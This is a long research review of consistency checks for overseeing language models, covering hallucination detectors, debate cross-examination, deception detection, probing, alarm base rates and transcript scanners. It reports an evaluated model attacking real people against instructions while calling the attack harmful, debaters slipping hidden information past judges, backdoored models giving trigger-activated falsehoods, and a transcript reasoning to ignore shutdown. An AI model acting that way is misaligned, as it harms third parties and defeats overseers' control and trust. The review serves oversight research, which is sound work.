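A model may also repeat an answer only because the prompt never changes. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tests this by putting a harmless sentence on the same topic before each question. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they added that an artist might release an EP in any year of a career. They collected 30 answers without added sentences and 30 with them. Their score, C3, is 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers, scaled from 0 to 1.

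Averaged over 16 models, C3 distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than simple agreement among repeated answers did. Its AUROC was 91.7% on arithmetic problems, compared with 86.1% for agreement, and 82.3% on short factual questions, compared with 79.2%. On high-school statistics, C3's AUROC was only 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and the models repeatedly gave stable wrong answers to a cluster of those questions. Wu and colleagues warn that "a model can be consistent and still wrong". C3 measures whether the spread of a model's answers changes when the extra sentence is added, so a model that guesses at random both with and without it could also get a high score.

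Rewording the question can expose some of the remaining errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under at least one rewording from those that persist, without any expression of doubt, under all of them. A consistency check can catch the first kind because the correct answer contradicts the original wrong one. It can't catch an error if the model gives the same wrong answer to every version.

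*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models change correct answers. The researchers found 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8%. In one case, the model could name the Brazilian who was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer when several simulated colleagues named someone else.

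They suggest also asking questions about neighbouring facts, such as other details of the person's career. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the neighbouring questions. If a model always answers the main question correctly and answers three neighbouring questions correctly 90%, 90% and 40% of the time, the score is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3), or about 0.69. In a test where simulated colleagues tried to mislead the Qwen model, its accuracy was 82.4% on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and 70.8% on the 35% with the lowest.

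The score seems to identify knowledge that a model won't easily abandon. But calculating it requires knowing the right answers to all the questions, which an overseer often doesn't. Xu and colleagues also ran these tests only on questions that the models had initially answered correctly, so their results don't show whether a low score indicates a wrong answer.

### Asking a second model

If a model keeps repeating a mistake, another model may not make it. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question, then used a second model's perplexity on that answer to measure how unexpected the answer was. When a Llama model answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 (it was 1941), a Qwen model gave "1942" a low probability. The method takes little computation because the second model only has to process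 the answer.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, this measure had an average AUROC of 73%, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. Pairs of similar-sized models from different companies worked well, so the second model didn't have to be much stronger. But for a Mistral and a Qwen model that were almost equally accurate on a set of trivia questions, the AUROC was 42%, worse than chance, while the Mistral model's own uncertainty reached 85%. Gorbett and Jana attribute the low score to failures that the two models share.

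A simpler method is to have the second model answer the question and check whether the two answers match. This did about as well as perplexity on MMLU and much better on school mathematics, where its AUROC was 90% compared with 62% for perplexity. But in some of the mathematics pairs, the second model solved 90% of the problems and the first solved only 24% or 37%, so comparing their answers was close to having an answer key. When neither model is known to be better, a disagreement shows only that at least one is wrong. All the models in these tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

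### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors find errors that a model repeats. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy, one of these detectors, had an AUROC of 82% to 92% on other errors but only 36% to 54% on self-consistent ones, which is no better than guessing.

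Part of that result follows from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors where the model's answers don't vary, and the method measures variation. Probes that read a model's internal activations don't have this problem and did better, but they still detected self-consistent errors less reliably than other errors. Adding a probe on a second model improved detection.

According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), the developers of semantic entropy did not mean it to catch these errors and explicitly treated confident mistakes as a separate problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that models often repeat, and found an AUROC of 58%.

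Tan and colleagues found that, among Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If the same trend holds for current models, consistency checks will catch a shrinking share of errors as models grow.

Repeated sampling can still reveal many errors, though. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* studied nine models and found that, in 16% to 47% of their wrong answers, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2. If each new sample has a 20% chance of being correct, the chance that ten samples are all wrong is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

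### Errors that models share

Tan and colleagues were optimistic about using a second model because different models rarely shared self-consistent errors. When one Qwen model made such an error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found far more overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

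These results conflict less than they seem to, because they are percentages of different things. Suppose one model gets 40 questions wrong, another gets 30 wrong, and both get 20 of the same questions wrong, giving the same wrong answer on 12. Kim and colleagues would report 12 out of 20, or 60%. Someone using the second model to check the first would care more about 12 out of 40, or 30%, which is the share of the first model's errors that the comparison would miss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides instead by all the cases where at least one model is wrong, which here gives 12 out of 50, or 24%. Tan and colleagues' figure is lower partly because it counts questions that the second model got right, and partly because both models had to repeat the error. Free-form answers also leave more ways to be wrong than multiple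 choice does.

In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since strong models that agree on a different answer from the official one are sometimes right. But overlap is also high in newer tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

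Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. If three forecasters make equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the error variance:

*r* + (1 − *r*)/3

Averaging the answers of three models leaves 85% of the variance when their correlation is 0.77, compared with 47% for three people whose correlation is 0.2. Agreement among the three models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three people with the same individual accuracy.

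Shared errors also affect LLM judges. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each combination of model and judge on questions with known answers, but overseers don't have known answers for the cases where they most need a consistency check.

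## Does inconsistency reveal deception, and does training for consistency weaken the signal?

A model deceives someone when it misleads them in pursuit of some goal other than informing them. Overseers worry about this more than about ordinary mistakes, and they hope that deception produces contradictions. An honest speaker can consult the same facts every time, but a liar has to remember the false story and extend it to each new question without contradicting it. Lawyers cross-examine witnesses for this reason. Cross-examination also appears in proposals for AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do.

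### Cross-examining a debater

Suppose the judge is Alice's doctor, and a dishonest debater argues that amoxicillin is safe for her. It claims that her allergy test was negative and that a negative test rules out an allergy. Alice has had a blood test, which often misses penicillin allergies, but not the more reliable skin test. The first claim is true if "test" means the blood test, and the second is roughly true only of the skin test. Whichever claim the opponent attacks, the debater can defend it by choosing the meaning of "test" that best supports it.

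Cross-examination removes this choice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater can erase the other's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to an answer. For example, the opponent could ask whether "test" means the blood test. With its memory erased, the dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is under attack, so it can't tell which answer is convenient. If it consistently answers yes, the opponent attacks the second claim. If it consistently answers no, the opponent attacks the first. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

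*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formally defines a debate in which the debaters and the judge can question independent copies of each debater that can't communicate with one another. In a simple protocol of this kind, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The judge's work grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million about doubles it.

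The protocol relies on the opponent to find the mistake, which isn't always possible. A dishonest debater can break a claim into many parts, one of them false, without either side knowing which. The opponent can then only guess which part to attack. Questioning copies of the debater presumably doesn't help, because they don't know which part is false either.

A debater can also pursue a hidden aim without saying anything false enough to lose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a protocol in which a debater reports a probability at every step and the judge tolerates small errors. By shifting its reports slightly in one direction, the debater can convey information the judge never asked for and still win with a correct verdict. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose a further consistency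 check for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds. This check limits the strategy but doesn't guarantee that the transcript conveys nothing else.

Evidence is mixed on whether models argue less well for things they don't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested models on subjective questions and found that they were more persuasive when defending their prior beliefs. But in direct comparisons, their arguments against those beliefs were rated higher for quality, especially clarity and relevance. Any disadvantage from arguing against one's beliefs wouldn't affect a debater that sincerely believes something false, because it isn't lying.

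### Careful liars and confused honest models

Suppose a lying model contradicts itself on 2% of questions, and an honest one does so on 0.5% because it gets confused. Over 100 independent questions, the chance of at least one contradiction is about 87% for the lying model (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) and about 39% for the honest one (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). A contradiction is then evidence of lying, though far from proof. But a more capable liar might contradict itself on only 0.1% of questions, which gives it about a 10% chance of doing so at least once. If the model being tested is either that liar or the honest model, a contradiction is evidence that it is honest.

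These rates are invented, but both kinds of model are plausible. GPT-4 gave probabilities for events and their negations that didn't add up to 1, with no apparent motive to mislead. Models also repeat some honest errors every time. A lying model can stay consistent more easily by changing one fact and reasoning honestly from there. If it treats Alice's allergy test as negative, its answers about her drugs, her file and her next appointment can all follow without further invention.

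### When a mismatch counts as deception

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) doesn't count a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer as deception on its own. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, reads the question, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. It can flag a contradiction between reasoning and answer only if the contradiction is consequential and there is evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. Responses with insufficient evidence count as not deceptive, as do ordinary errors and deceptive plans that the model considers and rejects. The judge agreed well with human annotators, with an F1 of 91.6% on deceptive responses.

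Suppose a model's reasoning concludes that Alice is allergic to penicillin, but its answer calls amoxicillin safe for her. The mismatch may be an oversight. If the reasoning also states that the alternative drug is expensive and that the doctor doesn't need to hear about the allergy, the mismatch would count as deception.

The researchers also looked for a subtler mismatch, between how likely models rated each of their answers to be true (belief) and how firmly they said they could defend it if challenged (commitment). Two of the benchmarks pressured models to mislead, though the prompts in the relevant tests didn't ask for false answers. In those tests, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash reported more commitment than belief, on average, for deceptive answers, and less commitment than belief for the rest.

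However, low belief alone detected deception better than this gap in all four combinations of model and benchmark, with an AUROC between 72% and 88%. A model that asserts an answer and then rates it as probably false is already inconsistent, and also measuring its commitment did not improve detection. The paper also reports an AUROC of up to 99%, but that figure comes from data that include instructions to lie, so the detector may partly be distinguishing between prompts.

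The models' low belief in their deceptive answers didn't depend entirely on the original conversation. When the two models saw their answers again in a fresh context, they gave the deceptive ones an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56 and the others 0.77 to 0.81. This is encouraging for overseers, who can ask a model how much it believes an answer without access to its internals, but the method works only as long as the model reports its doubts.

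### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

Researchers can also compare a model's actions with its stated beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models diagnostic tasks from four areas of medicine. A model stated the probability that a patient had a condition in one conversation, and chose what to do about the same patient in a separate one.

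A model that treats a patient with a 30% chance of illness may be cautious rather than inconsistent, so the researchers needed a test that didn't assume any particular preferences. They checked whether the model's choices contained information about the patients that its stated probabilities left out:

action ⊥ true condition | stated probability

Among patients with the same stated probability, the model's action should give no further information about who is ill. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of being ill, then treats some and sends the others home. If half of the treated patients turn out to be ill but only a tenth of the others, the model must have used information not reflected in the 30%. A model that acted at random would pass this test, so the researchers also checked that the model's choices shifted systematically as the stated probability rose.

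The models' stated beliefs did not fully capture what their choices revealed, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. A discrepancy doesn't have to involve concealment. A model that rounds its probabilities to a few familiar figures could fail the test because rounding discards information.

The UK AI Security Institute found a much more serious gap in October 2026. In an earlier cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that its target was a real, unrelated person, then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target.

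After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test, but its attack rate didn't change. Even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had called an attack harmful when asked. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

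The inconsistency exposed dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5 was lying when it answered the questions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may work less well during long, difficult tasks than when it answers direct questions. They also found signs of motivated reasoning. The model often justified continuing by claiming that the target was simulated, and all the clearly invalid arguments they identified supported that claim. In many runs, the models attacked without considering real-world harm in their reasoning.

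A monitor that read only Mythos 5's reasoning could have found a consistent account, in which the target was simulated and the attack did no harm. The conflict appears when someone compares the model's actions with the answers it gave in a separate conversation.

### Using consistency to search for truth

If truthful answers fit together, researchers might be able to find them by searching for consistency, without knowing any right answers. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applies this idea to a model's internal activations. It leaves the model unchanged and trains a probe as follows:

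1. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and records the model's activations for both.
2. It subtracts the average activation for "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for "No" statements. This makes it harder for the probe to succeed by reading which word comes at the end.
3. A linear probe turns the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" statement is true and p⁻ that the "No" statement is true.
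4. It adjusts the probe to minimise a loss, averaged over all the questions.

The loss for one question is:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term adds a penalty that grows with the smaller probability, which favours confident answers. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

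Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to encourage further mistakes. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on that model rose slightly, to 83.8%. This suggests that a probe can find correct information inside a model even when its output is wrong.

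However, the loss doesn't require the probe to find truth. It stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped, so a probe that finds every false answer gets the same loss as one that finds every true answer. Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two readings, though they also describe a way to choose between them, in principle, without labels.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raises the more serious objection that many features besides truth satisfy the loss. Any feature that assigns each question a yes or a no will satisfy it, such as the answer that Alice's mother would give. A probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when she would answer yes, and reverse them when she would answer no. The probabilities would always add up to 1, and the smaller one would always be 0, so the loss would be zero even if she were wrong about everything. The probe can find this feature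 only if the model's activations represent it, but models represent a great deal about what people believe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that the subtraction in step 2 removes the most prominent difference between the statements, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either.

### Training a model on its own consistent labels

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) uses consistency to train the model itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. The program searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score and then trains the model on them. The score is:

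U = α × mutual predictability − inconsistencies

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to the labels in this way, and α sets its weight. The second term counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, for example by marking two different answers to the same problem as true.

Without the second term, the program could score well by labelling every claim "true". If the model gives each of 100 sensible labels a probability of 0.9, their mutual predictability is 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5. If every label is "true", the model might give each one a probability of 0.99, for a better score of about −1.0. The rule against two true answers penalises this uniform labelling.

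There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program begins with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It repairs any inconsistencies this creates and keeps the change if the score improves. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a poor start, but does so less often as the search continues.

ICM matched training on correct labels for school mathematics and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, it beat training on labels from crowdworkers. It also guessed which of two blog posts a man had written with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about the same as a version trained with human labels, but it did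 better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

In a test designed to show where ICM fails, the model had to judge which of two poems was better according to an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The model was not told about this preference, and ICM did no better than random guessing. The labels could be perfectly coherent under the model's own idea of a good poem, which has nothing to do with the sun. ICM therefore depends on the model already having the right concept and on that concept organising the labels better than any other.

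*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain this theoretically. Mutual predictability approximates a broader measure of coherence, in which the model predicts each label from only the earlier ones. The two measures are close when there are enough labels that adding the later ones barely changes each prediction. Neither measure uses facts outside the model, so a high score means only that the labels fit the model's predictions, which may be wrong.

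### More truthful, or harder to catch?

A training penalty for inconsistency doesn't determine which of two conflicting outputs will change. Mythos 5's answers about its target were often right when its actions were wrong. Training could remove that conflict by stopping the attacks, or by teaching the model to answer that they are harmless, which would remove evidence of the danger without reducing it.

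The ICM results are the best reason for optimism about training for consistency, since a model trained on its own coherent labels became much better at identifying true claims on TruthfulQA. But they measure agreement with correct labels, and a model can recognise a true claim and still mislead someone about it. In earlier work that repaired answers without retraining, REFLEX made a model's beliefs more consistent without changing their overall accuracy, and adjusting forecasts to be consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate.

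Africa (2025), in *Thinking loosely on how different pictures of scalable oversight fit together*, suggests that the order of training may matter. Methods like ICM make a model more consistent with itself, so if its values are mostly alien to ours, they may spread those values further. He speculates that enough human feedback beforehand, for example through debate, could lead these methods to spread values closer to ours instead. The idea is informal and untested, but it fits the sun poems example, where coherence strengthened whatever concept the model already had.

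Asad and colleagues' experiments give some indication of when training weakens the signal. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 unethical choices, using examples that contained no instructions to deceive or reports of confidence. With ordinary prompts, the model's commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.1 while its reported belief in them hardly changed, so asking about belief would still have been a useful check.

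The result was different for models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever an irrelevant trigger appeared, such as a female name. With that trigger, a Gemma model and a Qwen model gave their false answers an average belief of 0.84 and 0.87 respectively. For the Qwen model, belief, commitment and word probabilities each separated false answers from true ones about as well as guessing. Asad and colleagues think these models behave as though they believe the false answers. An overseer who relied on reported belief would miss the falsehoods whether or not the models believe them.

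Neither experiment trained models for consistency, so they can't show how often such training would have this effect. They do show that a model's answer and its reported belief can come to agree on something false. Overseers could test for this by training on some consistency rules and keeping others for evaluation. If a model improves only on the rules it trained on, it has probably learned to pass those checks. If it improves on the others too, it may have become more truthful or just more consistent in its false claims. Overseers would have to compare its answers with independently established facts to find out which.

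## What happens when conflict scores are used to raise alarms?

Nobody can check everything a model writes against independent facts, so overseers have to choose what to look at. They usually do this by setting a threshold on a detector's scores. If the detector scores each transcript from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, it flags every transcript that scores above 0.5 and passes the rest.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a real conflict. The detector catches 80% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 3% of the other transcripts, so it flags 16 of the 20 and about 29 of the other 980. Even with a false positive rate of only 3%, just 16 of the roughly 45 flags, or about 35%, are correct. The table shows how the same detector performs when conflicts are more or less common.

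| Real conflicts per 10,000 transcripts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 240 | 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 294 | 35% |
| 20 | 16 | 299 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 300 | 0.5% |

Correct flags fall in step with the conflicts, while false flags stay near 300 because most transcripts never had a conflict. The same result comes from a short formula:

odds that a flag is right = (recall / false-flag rate) × odds of a conflict before the check

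In the example, the odds that a flag is right are (0.80 / 0.03) × (20 / 980), or about 0.54, which is a probability of 35%. The first factor depends on the detector and the second on the transcripts. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check citations, found that the programs' ranking stays the same at any base rate, but their usefulness changes. If 2% of citations were bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right.

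A higher threshold can improve the first factor. If it cut recall to 50% and the false-flag rate to 0.5%, the detector would raise about 15 flags on the 1,000 transcripts, 10 of them correct. It would also miss 10 real conflicts instead of 4.

Adjusting the alarm threshold helps only if false alarms tend to score lower than correct flags. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-6-sol gave its chosen label a probability of at least 0.9 in 88% of its decisions, and that 69% of its errors were among those decisions. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 would not correct those errors.

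Two judges with the same accuracy can raise very different numbers of alarms. When checking answers against source documents, gpt-6-sol and a cheaper Perplexity model both had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on sound answers) of about 83%. But gpt-6-sol missed 6% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 29% of the sound ones, while the Perplexity model missed 32% and wrongly flagged 3%. If 2% of answers were faulty, about 6% of gpt-6-sol's flags would be correct, compared with about 30% of the Perplexity model's.

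Both judges did worse than the detector in the example when they looked for self-contradictions in the CONTRADOC documents. The Perplexity model missed 45% and wrongly flagged 5% of the consistent documents, while gpt-6-sol missed 31% and wrongly flagged 13%. If 2% of documents contained conflicts, fewer than one in five of either model's flags would be correct.

False flags also distort estimates of how common conflicts are. An overseer who counted the flags in the example would report conflicts in 4.5% of transcripts, more than twice the true figure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a standard correction for this:

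true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

The corrected conflict rate here is (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 2%. The correction requires good estimates of both error rates, and when conflicts are rare, a small mistake in the false-flag rate matters most.

### Noticing a contradiction without being asked

A model working on another task may overlook a contradiction that it would report if asked. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested this with 91 short US tax cases. They made 108 contradictory versions by adding a conflicting fact to some of the cases. In one, Alice and Bob file their taxes both jointly and separately in 2017. The models had to return the tax due, or nothing if the facts didn't determine it.

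Four of the six models solved about 90% or more of the original cases. These four declined to answer only 0% to 15% of the contradictory versions and gave the original answer to 63% to 76% of them. GPT-5 mini, for example, still calculated that Alice owed $6,621. When asked instead whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had solved fewer than a third of the original cases, flagged 68% and 77%.

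The models wrongly reported a contradiction in 0% to 5.5% of the original cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 raised no false flags, but 91 cases are too few to establish that their false-flag rate is near zero. A model with the 3% rate from the worked example would have about a 6% chance of raising no false flags in 91 cases.

Repeating the task and looking for disagreement worked less well than asking about consistency. When the researchers compared three attempts at the tax calculation by each of the four stronger models, they caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions and raised more false flags. Most of the models ran with little or no randomness, though, so more varied attempts might have caught more.

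Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, report an even more complete failure to mention contradictions. They gave 16 open models chains of rules such as "If X₀ then X₁", with random names for the X's, and asked whether the last item was true. All seven instruction-tuned models, which answer without writing out their reasoning, followed chains of 128 steps perfectly. The researchers then took a chain of only five steps and added irrelevant rules and a statement contradicting an intermediate step, which made the expected answer "Indeterminate". Six of the seven models never gave that answer, and the seventh gave it once in 320 attempts. The nine reasoning models gave it between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time.

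These scores don't show that the models were unable to detect the contradiction. The prompt offered "True", "False" and "Indeterminate" but never explained that the last was for conflicting rules. "True" is even defensible, since in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement. The researchers tested no frontier models and never asked the models whether the rules were consistent, a question that made a large difference in the tax study. Small models can fail on much simpler material, however. In an example from *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), three small models were given the statements that John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than John. When asked who is taller, all three answered "John".

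A model's failure to mention a conflict while doing a task is very weak evidence that there wasn't one, so oversight should include a separate check for conflicts.

### Scanning the transcripts of safety evaluations

Safety researchers often read a model's reasoning for signs of what it is trying to do, which is useful only if the reasoning has some connection to the answer. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 reads each transcript and chooses the first description in an ordered list that fits the transcript. The table lists the six kinds of inconsistency and the share of each that the scanner classified correctly in a test.

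| Kind | What it means | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text never engages with the question | 80% |
| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues for incompatible things | 0% |
| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and reaches no conclusion | 50% |
| Reasoning reversal | The answer goes against the reasoning's conclusion | 75% |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific points from the reasoning | 62% |
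| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer | 83% |

The test had 60 transcripts. Santano made the inconsistent ones by editing real transcripts from one DeepSeek model. In one transcript, the model reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal, but the edited answer accepts the shutdown. Overall precision was 96% and recall was 71%. With the same instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 73% precision and 63% recall, so the results depend heavily on which model does the scanning.

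The scanner correctly classified none of the five transcripts with contradictory reasoning, the kind closest to the contradictions that other detectors look for. With so few transcripts, even a scanner that normally recognised 45% of such cases would miss all five about one time in 20. The scanner tested here may also have flagged some of them under another label.

Detecting inconsistency in reasoning is likely to be difficult because sound reasoning often argues for one option and then another before settling. The scanner is instructed not to count such exploration as inconsistency. *AbductionBench* (2026) likewise excuses a contradiction between two steps if the model later acknowledges or resolves it. As in a conversation, a judge therefore can't decide from the two conflicting statements alone.

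Santano then ran the scanner on real evaluations, where it flagged up to 26% of a model's transcripts. Some of the flagged mismatches are real. When asked which stage of its development a piece of code came from, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded in its reasoning that the question pointed to an evaluation, then answered "pretraining". Other flags may result from how the transcripts were recorded. Gemini provides only a summary of its reasoning, so the reasoning may look perfunctory only because the summary is. The scanner also flagged one DeepSeek transcript because it contained no reasoning.

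The paper gives no human labels for the real transcripts, so its percentages are rates of flags, not of confirmed inconsistencies. The scanner flagged none of the 15 consistent transcripts in the test, but a scanner that wrongly flags 18% of consistent transcripts would have a 5% chance of doing the same. Many of the flags on real transcripts could therefore be false.

### Near-perfect detection in radiology reports

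Detectors can do far better on radiology reports. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, ran Alibaba's Qwen3 on 95,582 real reports from a Chinese hospital. Two senior radiologists had found errors in 4.6% of them. Qwen3 caught 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were right, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the error-free reports.

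Most of the error types, such as "left" in place of "right" or centimetres in place of millimetres, were easier to detect than contradiction. For contradictions between a report's findings and its conclusion, such as a "clear fracture line" followed by "no definite fracture", precision was 75% and recall was 93%, which is still very good for such a rare problem.

*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes much worse results for OpenAI's o3 on 1,000 American radiology reports. With a single prompt, 6% of its flags were correct. When a smaller model first removed irrelevant text and o3 then checked its initial flags in a separate step, the figure rose to 16%. The number of flagged reports fell from about 190 to 88, while the number of real errors found rose from 12 to 14.

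Errors were rarer in this sample because doctors had already marked the reports as error-free, but that explains only part of the gap. Even the improved system wrongly flagged about 7.5% of the reports without errors. If 4.6% of all the reports had contained errors and the system had caught every one, only 39% of its flags would have been correct. The scoring was also stricter, because it counted flagged typing errors as false alarms, whereas Wang and colleagues counted them as errors.

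*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) reports the highest score, but on a narrower task. The researchers trained a small language model to compare a report with an image classifier's scores for nine findings. The model judged 98.5% of the test pairs correctly and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the consistent ones. But the researchers built the pairs by matching reports with other patients' scores, half of the pairs were inconsistent, and a program supplied the labels, so the result doesn't show that the model can find doctors' mistakes.

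These tasks are easier than scanning a conversation or a model's reasoning, partly because the evidence is fixed. A report describes one patient and usually one examination, so the detector seldom has to work out whether two statements concern the same person or whether the facts have changed. False alarms still occur when two statements seem to be about the same thing but aren't. For example, Kim and colleagues' simpler systems reported a conflict between a statement that the pelvis had no masses and one that the pelvic bones had metastases, although the first was about the pelvic cavity.

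The categories of error are also clear. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) includes a prompt that asks whether the conclusion fits the findings and lists errors such as the wrong side, site or severity. Clear categories helped in the tax cases too. The four stronger models caught 95% to 97% of conflicts between filing jointly and filing separately, but only 30% to 59% of conflicts between having a child and having no dependents. The second pair isn't a strict contradiction, because a child counts as a dependent only under certain conditions.

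Cheng and colleagues' model needed training on the task. Before training, it was right only 53% of the time and flagged most of the consistent pairs. Qwen3 did well with instructions alone, but general ability isn't always enough. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* reports that those two models failed at a similar task without examples.

### Which flags can block an output?

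The right threshold depends on what a flag does. If the score is a well-calibrated probability *p* that there is a conflict, flagging costs less than passing when

*p* > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false flag and M the cost of a missed conflict. If a false flag wastes a minute of a reviewer's time and a miss does as much harm as 20 wasted minutes, the overseer should flag anything above about 5%. If a false flag blocks an urgent answer and does nine times as much harm as a miss, the threshold should be 90%.

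A detector's probabilities have to be accurate for the cases it will be used on. If a score corresponds to a 90% chance of conflict on a test set where half the cases are conflicts, the same score corresponds to only about a 16% chance when 2% of cases are conflicts. An overseer who relied on that test and blocked everything scoring above 0.9 would mostly block sound outputs.

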